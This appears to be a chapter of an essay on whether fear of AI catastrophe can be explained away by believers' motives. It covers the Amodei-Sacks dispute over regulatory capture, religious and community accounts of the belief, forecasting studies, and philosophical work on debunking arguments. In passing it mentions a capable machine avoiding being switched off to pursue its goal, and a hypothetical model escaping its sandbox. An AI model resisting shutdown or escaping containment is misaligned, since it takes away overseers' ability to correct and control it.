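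On 15 August Amodei replied on X that his critics were offering a false choice between regulation that concentrates power in a few companies and no regulation at all. He said that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the frontier companies down and help smaller ones. His main example was SB 53, a Californian law that Anthropic had supported and that, he said, completely exempts companies below a threshold of $500 million. He also favoured stricter tests for the most capable models, and a limit on the pace of the leading companies that would not apply to those catching up. He argued that AI concentrates power in any case, because training it takes so much computing power. He blamed the public mood on a "crisis of trust" and said the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

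Sacks answered two days later, pointing out that Amodei had not personally denied Baker's story. According to The Indian Express, he also argued that governments often regulate because wealthy industry groups persuade them to write the rules those groups want. He wrote that a new agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and that China would pull ahead while American models waited for approval.

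Industries often shape their own regulation, but this doesn't answer Amodei's point about exemptions, since a rule that small companies don't have to follow can't drive them out. The complaint about queues fits the capture theory even less well. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had just announced a job at OpenAI, wrote in June that a new model earns most of its money in its first few months, and that every week of delay shortens that period (quoted in Willison 2026). A queue for approval would therefore cost the companies with the newest models, including Anthropic, the most. A company in the lead might still accept the delay if its rivals had to wait too.

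In September Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier, so if their unreleased models frightened them, they should "go ahead" and slow down without asking for a law. If they refused, he argued, it would show that they only wanted regulatory capture. But a company that really is frightened might also refuse, because it may fear that a less careful rival will overtake it. A year earlier, Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quoted him as saying that five American companies were competing vigorously. If both descriptions were accurate, the field narrowed from five companies to two without the federal approval system that he accuses Anthropic of seeking, though capture might preserve the duopoly.

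On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He also called for a law that would let the government block dangerous models before training as well as before release. Sacks replied with his most specific evidence so far. According to the Korean news site OhmyNews, he said Anthropic's lobbyists wanted the law to cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, so that threshold would also cover many smaller companies, and perhaps even start-ups that only adapt someone else's model.

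If Sacks has described the proposal accurately, it seems to conflict with Amodei's claim that his policies favour challengers. The conflict is much smaller if the proposal also exempts companies with low revenue, as Amodei says SB 53 does, because start-ups could then escape a low computing threshold. A rule may also be worth having even if it helps large companies somewhat. Kahn argues that big restaurant chains find food-safety rules easier to meet, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and people are better off with the rules.

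### The same charge against those who dismiss the risk

Many prominent sceptics also have money at stake. The Trichordist's *@DavidSacks Isn’t a Neutral Observer* accuses Sacks of "overlapping financial ties" to the AI companies he discusses, and Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that new rules would burden. Baker said openly that he wanted Amodei to be more positive partly because bad publicity was making business difficult for AI companies.

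Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies depend on. Dossier, a site that admires him, reports that he called the warnings of doom "made up". Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI companies slowed down, and it would lose customers under the limits Anthropic has lobbied for on exports of advanced chips to China. Huang's case also counts against the advertising theory, because he would have about as much reason as Amodei to frighten people if that were the best way to sell AI.

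Mark Zuckerberg's company, Meta, has released models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Townhall calls Meta the competitor most exposed to a federal approval process. Zuckerberg published a long manifesto on AI in August 2026, and Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* argues that he misunderstands what powerful AI would be. The article discloses that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic. The writer may well be right about Zuckerberg, but a reader who dismisses everyone with an interest would have to dismiss this critique too.

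LeCun now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up that builds the kind of model he thinks should replace large language models. His company benefits if investors believe that Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen the wrong approach. He ridiculed the idea of an existential threat from AI before he founded the company, so the company can't be the origin of his view. But he was working for Meta at the time and had an interest there as well.

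The companies' positions on open models follow their commercial interests quite closely. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Palantir and others signed a letter that urged Congress not to impose blanket restrictions on open-weight models. It also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, which helps lagging companies catch up. Willison notes that Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. Three days later, Anthropic published its own position, in which Amodei stressed the danger of authoritarian governments building powerful AI.

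Nvidia's interest in dismissing the risk is easier to trace than Anthropic's interest in warning of it. Nvidia sells more chips when there are fewer restrictions, whereas Anthropic gains from fear only if that fear attracts customers or leads to a law that hurts its rivals more than it hurts Anthropic. This is a reason to give Huang's reassurance little weight as testimony, though he could still be right.

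### What each explanation predicts

Critics often support these charges by pointing to the suspicious timing of warnings. Olson notes that the Mythos warning came before a share sale, and OhmyNews notes that Amodei's second essay appeared just as Google's newest model was catching up with Anthropic's. By 2026, however, there was a launch, a funding round or a rival's release nearly every month, so almost any warning would have coincided with one. A better test is to compare what people said before and after they had something to gain, and to check whether people with nothing to gain say the same. The last row of the table applies this test to the sceptics.

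| Explanation | Timing | People without a stake | Conduct towards regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Warnings cluster around launches and share sales, and stress abilities that customers would pay for | They worry mainly after hearing company publicity | Companies welcome rules in general but resist any that delay a release |
| Regulatory capture | Warnings begin once a company has a lead to protect, and grow as cheaper rivals catch up | Those who compete with no one have no special reason to worry | Companies favour licences, audits and low thresholds, and oppose liability and exemptions for small firms |
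| Distraction from present harms | Warnings increase during lawsuits, scandals and debates about current products | Those who worry about extinction care less than others about present harms | Companies support rules for future systems and oppose rules on copyright, labour or bias |
| Careers and funding | People become alarmed after they take a job or grant in AI safety, and calmer after they leave | They worry much less than people who work in AI safety | Safety groups favour rules that create work for evaluators, even where these hurt AI companies |
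| Profit from dismissing risk | Reassurance increases when export limits or safety rules threaten sales | They worry more than investors and chip makers do | Companies oppose any rule that would reduce sales, and accept rules that burden only their rivals |

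## The view that the beliefs are a faith or a product of a closed community

Self-interest does little to explain the earliest believers. The extropians were discussing superhuman machines on their mailing list in the 1990s, long before any frontier company could profit from the subject. Émile Torres spent ten years in similar circles and now criticises them. In the podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Torres said that the profit motive is at most half of the explanation for the leading AI companies. On this account, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg founded DeepMind because they already believed that superhuman AI would be the most important event in human history, and Google later bought the company because it hoped to make money.

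If Torres is right, explaining the beliefs requires knowing where the ideas came from. Some scholars trace them to Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. Others point to a close-knit community that recruits and funds people who share its views.

### An apocalypse without God

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion and technology, made the best-known version of the religious argument. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the hope that people will live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular science writing about robots and AI, whose authors resent the limits of the body and hope to escape them. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec are the usual examples. In a later article, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, he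 attributes belief in transcendently intelligent computers and uploaded minds to pervasive Judaeo-Christian ideas about the apocalypse, and says it spread through outlets as different as Rolling Stone and US government reports.

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) extends the comparison to people who expect doom. Thelot divides the typical end-times story into six stages: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, an intervention by a higher power, and a utopia. In the AI version, people have flawed bodies and limited minds, and technologists promise to free them. Machines take jobs and disrupt society, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals threatens to end humanity. A few brilliant researchers then work out how to control it, and an age of abundance follows. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed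 ancient anxieties".

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the template fits real dangers as well as imaginary ones. Thelot illustrates the intervention stage with scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and if astronomers found a large one on a collision course, their account of the danger would include a warning, a threat to survival and a hoped-for rescue. A good fit with the template therefore doesn't show whether the danger from AI is real or imaginary.

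Thelot also builds the six stages out of beliefs that different people hold. The flawed body and the digital paradise come mostly from optimists like Kurzweil. The threat to survival comes from pessimists like Yudkowsky, and in Thelot's summary of their scenario, the machine destroys everyone, so nobody is left to enjoy the utopia. Ancient apocalypses encouraged people during hardship or persecution, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?*, which quotes Geraci's explanation that "God is promising a new world". A wish for similar comfort could explain some of Kurzweil's appeal. It doesn't explain well why people expect extinction, although they might still enjoy feeling important because they know a terrible secret.

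Torres's version of the argument is better because it doesn't need the optimists and pessimists to agree about the ending. Torres says both camps think superintelligence will bring either a utopia among the stars or, by default, the destruction of humanity. Both assume that one event will decide everything, and religious habits of thought might well make that assumption feel natural. This is a good reason to ask believers why they neglect outcomes in between. But not everyone concerned about AI assumes this, since Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of power with no decisive moment.

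Even where the resemblance is close, it could have several causes. A writer might have absorbed the story from a religious culture. He might also have reached it independently, because any account of a great danger that people may survive follows roughly the same pattern. Or writers might have told many different stories about AI, and the public remembered the familiar one. Geraci's evidence about magazines and government reports fits the last possibility best, since it concerns how the ideas spread. Showing that religion produced the ideas would take evidence about particular authors, such as what they had read or how they were brought up.

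Comparing cultures is another way to test the causal claim. Geraci notes that different approaches to the technology are common in Japan. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and found that Asian respondents expected AI to outperform humans at all tasks much sooner than North Americans did. If Judaeo-Christian culture made people expect superhuman machines soon, the North Americans should have given the earlier dates. This is only modest evidence against Geraci, because expecting such machines soon is different from expecting a paradise or a catastrophe, and researchers in Asia may read the same books as their American colleagues.

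A more direct test would ask the same people about their religious beliefs and about AI, but the religious explanation could fit almost any result. If devout people worried more about AI, that would suggest they had carried an old expectation over to a new subject, while more worry among atheists would suggest that AI had filled a gap left by religion. Researchers would need to choose between these predictions before seeing the answers.

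Thelot's one argument that doesn't depend on resemblance is that Wikipedia lists more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world. The list shows that people often make such predictions without good grounds, so a prediction of doom alone is weak evidence for it. But the failure of every prediction on the list is less informative than it looks, because most of the entries are religious and nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

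### Predicting a rescue from death

One form of the religious explanation is easy to check. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, proposed the "Maes-Garreau law", named after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, it holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall at the latest date the predictor could still live to see. For the singularity, this would mean that people choose a date that lets the machines save them from dying. If everyone expected to live to 80, a 40-year-old should predict the singularity in about 40 years and a 70-year-old in about ten.

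*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested this on a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, had collected them from published sources. Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. For 55 of them, he and Sotala could estimate when the predictor would die, and they calculated the gap between that date and the predicted arrival of AI. If the law were true, most of the gaps would be close to zero.

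Only 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent, were within five years of zero, and Armstrong and Sotala rejected the law. They didn't work out how many would fall there by chance, but if the gaps were spread evenly over the 60 years centred on the predictor's death, roughly nine would, only slightly fewer than the actual 12. The law also implies that older people should predict much shorter waits, which would produce a strong negative correlation between age and predicted time to AI. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, found a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero.

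This is fairly good evidence against the law as Kelly stated it, though 55 predictions is a small sample, and the institute that collected them existed to prevent a catastrophe from AI. People may still prefer any date within their own lifetime, since a 30-year-old who predicts the singularity in ten years expects to see it, as does one who predicts it in fifty. The law also covers only favourable predictions, and someone who expects AI to kill him in 2040 hasn't chosen that date in order to be saved.

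Armstrong and Sotala found more support for another old joke about AI, that it is always about 20 years away. A prediction of that length makes the work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong during the predictor's career. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34 per cent) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39 per cent). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert and non-expert predictions were indistinguishable.

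Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reports that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake, and that they agree. They had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each prediction was justified, with "expert authority" as one of the options, as recording whether the predictor was an expert. Brooks, Kurzweil, Good and others therefore appeared in both groups, so the similarity between the groups is unsurprising.

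Armstrong then redid the analysis with four groups, as reported in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*. Researchers working on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, put human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead in 54 per cent of their predictions, compared with 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". AI Impacts has also cut the database from 95 predictions to 65 without re-testing the original findings, according to its page on the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, so these percentages are approximate.

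The new breakdown suggests that people's predictions vary with the group they belong to. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* notes that optimists about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, so this may be a selection effect. Selection effects also complicate explanations that appeal to the AI safety community.

### The community around AI safety

Much of that community grew out of two overlapping movements. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them are longtermists, who think protecting the distant future is among the most important things anyone can do. Rationalists want to improve their own reasoning, and many of them gathered online around Yudkowsky's writing.

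In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), the information scholar Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues argue that groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", which they define as a community with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. To explain how this community develops and maintains itself, they analyse four of its activities: building a community through web forums and careers advice, forecasting AI progress, publishing safety research, and running prize competitions.

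They begin with an imaginary computer science student who wants to use her skills ethically. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and finds forums where people debate what AI will do to humanity. She decides to make a career of reducing the risk and takes a job at a company that builds large language models. In her spare time, she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Nobody has deceived her, but at each step more of the people around her agree with each other.

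A closed community could make a belief look better supported than it is, even if no one in it is dishonest or foolish. If a hundred people independently conclude that AI is dangerous, their agreement is strong evidence, but if they all read the same posts, it may be little better evidence than one person's judgement. Members can make this worse by citing each other's forecasts as if they were separate findings. So can a prize sponsor who pays only for work on questions that already assume the danger is real.

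Money extends the community's reach. Ahmed told Hendrix that FTX Future Fund, which distributed the fortune of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, sometimes paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching. Some saw it as just another grant and didn't look into the ideas behind it. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue that published the study, said in the same interview that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimates that about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety. Non-expert readers might take their views for the field's consensus.

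The collapse of FTX in 2022 offers a rough test of how much the money mattered. If Bankman-Fried's money had been sustaining the beliefs, they should have weakened when it disappeared. Ahmed had wondered whether the community would dissolve within a year, and asked her co-authors why it would then have been worth studying. The community grew instead. However, other rich donors remained, and AI was improving quickly, which gave people a separate reason to take an interest.

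Ahmed also recalls meeting people wearing effective altruism merchandise who told her, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." This supports part of the social explanation, since friendship seems to draw people in. But these people stayed without accepting all of the beliefs, so belonging to the community doesn't automatically produce agreement.

Researchers could use an AI safety training programme that turns away many applicants to help find out whether the community persuades people to worry about AI or attracts people already inclined to. They could compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, asking both groups about AI risk a few years later. If the accepted applicants were much more worried than the rejected ones, the community would be producing some of the belief. If both groups were equally worried, the community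 would mostly be attracting people already inclined to worry.

The worry also didn't start with this community. Turing, Good and Wiener had described machines escaping human control by 1960, before any of these forums or funders existed. The community may have made the worry much more common, and it may have determined which version most people hear.

### Whether other fields are any different

An obvious reply to Ahmed and her colleagues is that every research field does these things. Biologists recruit students, award prizes and depend on funders who think biology is important, and this is no reason to doubt what they say about cells. The study deliberately describes one community in detail and largely leaves out parallel ones, such as researchers who work on AI ethics. Without a comparison, it can't show whether AI safety recruits or funds its members in an unusual way.

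The journal issue that published the study is also an example of field-building. Jenna Burrell, the other editor, told Hendrix that she had asked around for papers about power in AI that had not found a journal, including one of her own. She and Metcalf found one willing to take them all, and the contributors reviewed each other's work. Metcalf called this a "supportive peer review process" and said that earlier reviewers had complained of papers that were too negative or generalised too much about people. Critics of AI safety therefore also have a network of sympathetic colleagues who help each other publish. The arguments of both the critics and the people they study may still be good.

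Explanations based on who the believers are have a similar problem. Thelot describes the main visionaries of AI as overwhelmingly Western, male and technocratic, and names Altman, Musk, Bostrom and Kurzweil. But those four disagree about how dangerous AI is, and Brooks, LeCun and Andreessen, who fit the same description, reject the fear altogether. Finding that effective altruists or rationalists are mostly young, male or highly educated would explain their concern only if equally young, male and educated people outside those groups were less concerned.

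Critics also disagree about how closed the community is. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and lost some of the strengths of universities along with the drawbacks. A reader's reply, also published by Transformer, agrees and adds that the community explains itself badly to outsiders, with abstract calculations about billions of future lives and few human stories. Ahmed, by contrast, thinks its influence on the media and policy has been "extraordinarily effective". Both could be true if its members mostly talk to each other but also hold useful jobs elsewhere. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper listed for a conference in August 2026, partly supports this. It maps who works with whom in a selection of AI safety publications, and finds researchers with mixed credentials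 who connect universities with for-profit companies.

Whether outsiders check a field's claims matters more than whether the field recruits people who agree with it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on making AI systems safe, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the system in support of its main claim. The sample was a small pilot coded by one person, and Navaie calculates that the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Even at that share, such checks would be uncommon. They are more important here than in most fields, because people who predict a catastrophe can't wait for it to happen to find out whether they were right.

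Navaie notes that independent verification is limited in mainstream AI research too, so the lack of it isn't unique to people who fear extinction. Nine of the ten papers also discussed their limitations in some detail. The papers concern methods such as training models on human feedback and testing them for dangerous behaviour, so a failure to replicate one would undermine a claim about how to make AI safe, which could just as easily be a reason to worry more.

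## Whether a believer's profile reveals the reasons, and whether the reasons matter

Someone could show that everyone who fears AI is ignorant, self-interested and moved by faith, and still not know whether AI is dangerous. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, made this point in the 1940s with the example of a man who adds up his accounts and concludes that he has plenty of money in the bank. A friend who suspects wishful thinking can't learn whether the total is right by studying the man's wishes. Lewis wrote, in a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, that the only way to find out is to "sit down and work through the sum yourself".

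*The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay from the rationalist forum LessWrong, applies the same rule to technical questions. Where technical arguments exist, they take priority over amateur psychoanalysis of the people involved. There are plenty of technical arguments about AI. Whether a machine trained to do one thing will end up pursuing another doesn't depend on who raised the question. Finding the flaw in an argument answers everyone who relies on it, while exposing one executive's motives doesn't answer other believers, who may have no financial stake.

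But the man in Lewis's example has a short sum to check and all the bank statements. Few people can check the whole case about AI, and some of the evidence, such as what Anthropic's Mythos model could do, is held inside the companies. An expert with a motive can mislead by choosing which true facts to mention, just as an accountant can add correctly but leave out the withdrawals. So anyone who relies on a speaker for facts has some reason to ask about the speaker.

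*The Genetic Fallacy* accepts this too. People who lose trust in a source should doubt what they learned from it without rejecting it outright, and should be very suspicious if they still believe its early suggestions. For example, someone who first came to fear AI through a forecast that the singularity would come in 2021 should have rechecked what else they had learned from the same forecaster.

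A critic who tries to debunk a belief by explaining why people hold it makes two inferences, and either can be wrong even if the other is right. The critic first infers the cause of the belief from a fact about the believers, such as where they work. The critic then infers from that cause whether the belief is true, or whether anyone should trust it.

### From a profile to a cause

If a survey at an AI company found that the safety staff worry about catastrophe more than the other engineers do, that difference could have arisen in at least four ways.

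People may have applied to join the safety team because they already feared AI, while those who didn't fear it went elsewhere. Torres tells roughly this story about the founders of DeepMind.

People may instead have joined the team with ordinary views and become worried there. Salaries or social pressure can cause that change, as critics tend to assume, but so can what people learn on the job. A nurse who takes infections more seriously after a year on a ward has probably learned from working there.

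The worry and the job may also have a common cause. A person who likes following abstract arguments to uncomfortable conclusions might find the case for AI risk convincing and also enjoy safety research. If so, she would worry just as much in an unrelated job.

The gap may also come from who replied, even if the two groups are equally worried. Suppose 30 of the 100 safety staff are worried, and so are 30 per cent of the other engineers. Of the 30 worried safety staff, 24 reply because they think the survey is important, but only 14 of their 70 unworried colleagues do. Worried people then make up 63 per cent of the safety team's replies. If the other engineers reply at the same rate whether or not they are worried, their figure stays at 30 per cent, and the survey reports a large gap that doesn't exist in the company. This happens only if worry affects reply rates differently in the two groups.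 If only worried people replied in both, everyone in the survey would be worried and there would be no gap.

Researchers can tell these histories apart, but not with a single survey. If the worry came first, recruits should be about as worried on their first day as they are two years later. If the job produced it, the worry should grow the longer people stay, and people who resign might lose some of it. If a common trait is responsible, people with that trait should worry in other jobs too. If the gap came from who replied, it should shrink when researchers follow up with the people who didn't answer. The histories can also combine, as when a slightly worried person joins the team and becomes very worried. Severin Field's survey looked for a link between worry and knowledge of the safety literature, and the same four explanations could apply to any such link.

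Inferring what individuals are like from group averages is even riskier. In 1950 the sociologist W. S. Robinson showed that American states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants themselves were somewhat less likely to be literate than people born in the country. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where more of the native-born population could read. Concluding from the state averages that immigrants were more literate would be a mistake, which social scientists call the ecological fallacy. Someone would make the same mistake about AI if they saw that worry is more common at companies where most of the staff own shares, and concluded that owning shares makes people worry. The worried people at those companies might be the minority who own none.

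Even when a link between profile and belief holds for individuals, it is better for guessing what someone believes than for explaining why. Someone who works on AI safety probably worries about AI. She may have started worrying because of a paper, an experiment, a friend or a salary, and the obvious way to find out is to ask her.

### What believers give as their reasons

More than 50,000 people signed the March 2023 letter that called for a pause. The letter warned of existential risk, but signing it did not necessarily mean that a person feared extinction. For *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the earliest signatories for their reasons. They emailed the first hundred with public email addresses and nearly all the early ones connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and spoke to 21 signatories in person.

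Hardly any of these signatories had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" described in parts of the letter. One anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", but valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to get regulators' attention. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.

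Their worries were just as mixed. Phillip Isola of MIT was most concerned about countries using AI in war. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, feared that criminals would use AI to clone people's voices and fake kidnappings, or to help make poisons that could kill many people. Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya. Others talked about jobs, false information and the power of a few companies. James Koppel, a software researcher, feared extinction and argued that nobody should develop powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity.

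Many of these people shared a more basic complaint that companies were selling systems whose workings nobody understood. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), pointed out that such a system finds the best way to do what its designers specified, and that they can't know in advance what it will find. The argument for existential risk starts from the same technical premise, so two people can accept that premise, sign the same letter and still disagree about whether AI could end humanity.

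These interviews weaken the charge that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, at least for the signatories, many of whom signed because of those harms. They also show that the number of signatures on a long letter is a poor measure of how many people expect catastrophe. A signature on a very short statement, such as the one on extinction that followed in May 2023, is easier to interpret, but it reveals even less about the signer's reasons.

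Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course, without peer review, and they admit that the sample is small and biased. Most of the people they emailed did not contribute. Those who did spoke after weeks of public argument about the letter and approved how the paper presented them. Some may have played down a belief that had begun to sound embarrassing.

Vael Gates took a better sample, though an earlier one, interviewing 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 were selected at random from people who had submitted papers to two large machine-learning conferences, and five were recommended. The researchers still had to agree to talk for 40 to 60 minutes, but they hadn't entered the sample by signing anything or joining a safety group. Eighty-three later let Gates share their transcripts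 anonymously, so others can check how the project classified what they said.

Gates asked about two arguments in particular, the alignment problem and instrumental incentives. The alignment problem is the difficulty of making a system pursue what its designers actually want. Instrumental incentives are things that would help a system achieve almost any goal. For example, a machine told to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently capable one would have a reason to avoid that. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

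That figure is self-reported, and a lasting effect need not mean more worry. Still, an hour of conversation doesn't change anyone's employer, income or upbringing, so if about half of these researchers really did change their minds in some way, their profiles alone can't explain what they believed afterwards. Gates also examined whether demographic information predicts which conversations have lasting effects. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates calls this "a messy process" and says the working was not fit to release, so its conclusions are weak evidence either way.

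Researchers seem to care who is speaking. Gates found that people in machine learning preferred material about AI risk aimed at their field, most of it written by other machine-learning researchers. They may trust colleagues more, or the material may answer the questions they would ask.

Longer interviews can pick up views that don't fit a questionnaire. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts about what the field is trying to achieve, which deliberately avoided the details of technical concepts and philosophical arguments. This is a sensible way to learn how the experts see their work as a whole. It is less useful for finding out which argument first convinced them, and it can't show whether people outside the field have heard the same argument and rejected it.

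The reasons people give for a belief are evidence of why they hold it, but people often don't know why. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but when asked why, they talked about the stockings and none mentioned the position. An AI researcher might likewise cite a technical paper when her friends' opinion influenced her more, and a sceptic might cite the limits of language models when he is sceptical mainly because he dislikes the people who disagree with him.

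A stated reason for a belief is more credible if the belief changes when the reason no longer holds. Someone who says she worries because nobody understands how the models work should worry less if researchers learn to read their inner workings reliably. If she instead finds a new reason and remains as worried as before, her first answer was probably incomplete. The same goes for a sceptic who says that AI is harmless because it can't do some task, and remains just as calm once it can.

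### When an origin undermines a belief

A critic who has found the true cause of a belief still has to show that the cause makes the belief less credible. Lewis invented the word "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be wrong. He named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, whose father correctly maintained that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replied that he only said so because he was a man.

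Lewis thought that Bulverists credit themselves with reasons and everyone else with mere causes. But he treats a reason as a special kind of cause in a passage that a reader quotes under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017). Roger White's *You just believe that because* (2010) gives an example. White believes that his friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good ground for it. In the same way, a researcher may worry about AI because a model she was testing got out of its sandbox. Explaining her worry by that experience doesn't discredit it, since the experience is also a reason to worry.

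Philosophers think some arguments from a belief's origins avoid the genetic fallacy. Korman, in *Debunking arguments*, finds such arguments in debates about morality, mathematics, free will, colour and religion. Each moves from a claim about what does or doesn't explain a belief to a negative assessment of that belief. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, examines the version that appeals to evolution. Its usual form is that natural selection explains a moral belief but doesn't track moral truth, so the belief is unjustified.

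Calling a belief unjustified is a weaker claim than calling it false. If a coin toss decided whether a man feared AI, his fear would be unjustified, but the toss would not be evidence that AI is safe. Jong and Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, distinguish "off-track" processes, such as the coin toss, from processes that lead people towards falsehood. Only the second kind would be evidence against the resulting beliefs. A critic who wants to show that AI is safe by explaining why people fear it would need to find a process that makes people more afraid when there is less to fear.

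*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) gives the most useful account of when a belief's origin matters. An irrelevant influence helps to produce a belief but has no bearing on whether it is true. Every belief has such influences, so they can't all be damaging. Vavova imagines a volunteer in an experiment who watches a short video and then reads data on whether pets help chronically ill old people. The data seem to her overwhelming evidence that they do, so she buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then write to tell her that the video shown to half the volunteers contained hidden cues that pushed them towards one reading of the data, and that all of those volunteers found that reading convincing. The experimenters can't tell her which half she was in.

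She should become less confident. She can't argue that she must have been in the lucky half because pets obviously do help, since that assumes the disputed belief is true. The experimenter might also have been influenced by hidden cues that someone else planted, but has no evidence of this and so needn't worry. Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it.

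The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard in 1961, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction about meaning that those from Harvard tended to reject, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen thought the two universities trained philosophers equally well. Vavova argues that this gave him reason for doubt, since the choice of university affected people's conclusions without making either group better at finding the truth.

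The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed, holding that a person with good arguments can count it as luck that his upbringing led him to them. On that view, the volunteer could keep her belief and her puppy without reconsidering either, which seems wrong. White thought Cohen should be troubled only by the fact that other intelligent people disagreed with him. Vavova answers that if an evil dictator brainwashed everybody into holding the same belief, anyone who learned of it would still have reason to doubt that belief.

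Two engineers could be in Cohen's position. One chose a job at Meta and the other a job at Anthropic because of where the offices were, and each now holds the view of AI risk that is common among their colleagues. If they think the two companies are equally good places to learn about AI, both have a reason to be less sure of their views. The engineer at Anthropic might answer that her company studies dangerous behaviour more closely, and the engineer at Meta might answer that Meta studies more closely how its models behave once anyone can download them. Either could be right, but each would need to show this without assuming that AI is dangerous or that it is safe.

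Based on this work, a belief's origin undermines it when the process that produced the belief would have done so whether or not it was true, and the believer has no independent support for it. A man who fears AI only because of a film about killer robots meets both conditions. The studio would have made the film even if AI were harmless, and he has no other reason for his fear. If he later reads Wiener on machines that pursue badly specified goals and finds the argument sound, he has independent support, and the film no longer matters much.

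Cases are harder when the support may not be independent. The film might have frightened the man so much that any argument for danger now looks sound to him. Then he can't fully trust his own opinion of Wiener, and would learn more from people who were never frightened. Critics of the AI safety community suspect something similar of its members. The best test would be whether outsiders find the same arguments convincing, and Gates's interviews are an early and imperfect attempt at this.

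Some critics need only argue that people should be less confident in a belief, not that they should believe the opposite. *That is just what they want you to believe* (2018), a paper in political philosophy, defends an argument of this kind, based on the suspicion that the economic elite want people to hold the belief. To apply the argument to AI, a critic would have to show that what powerful people want explains what the public believes. That is harder when powerful people want different things, as Huang and Amodei seem to.

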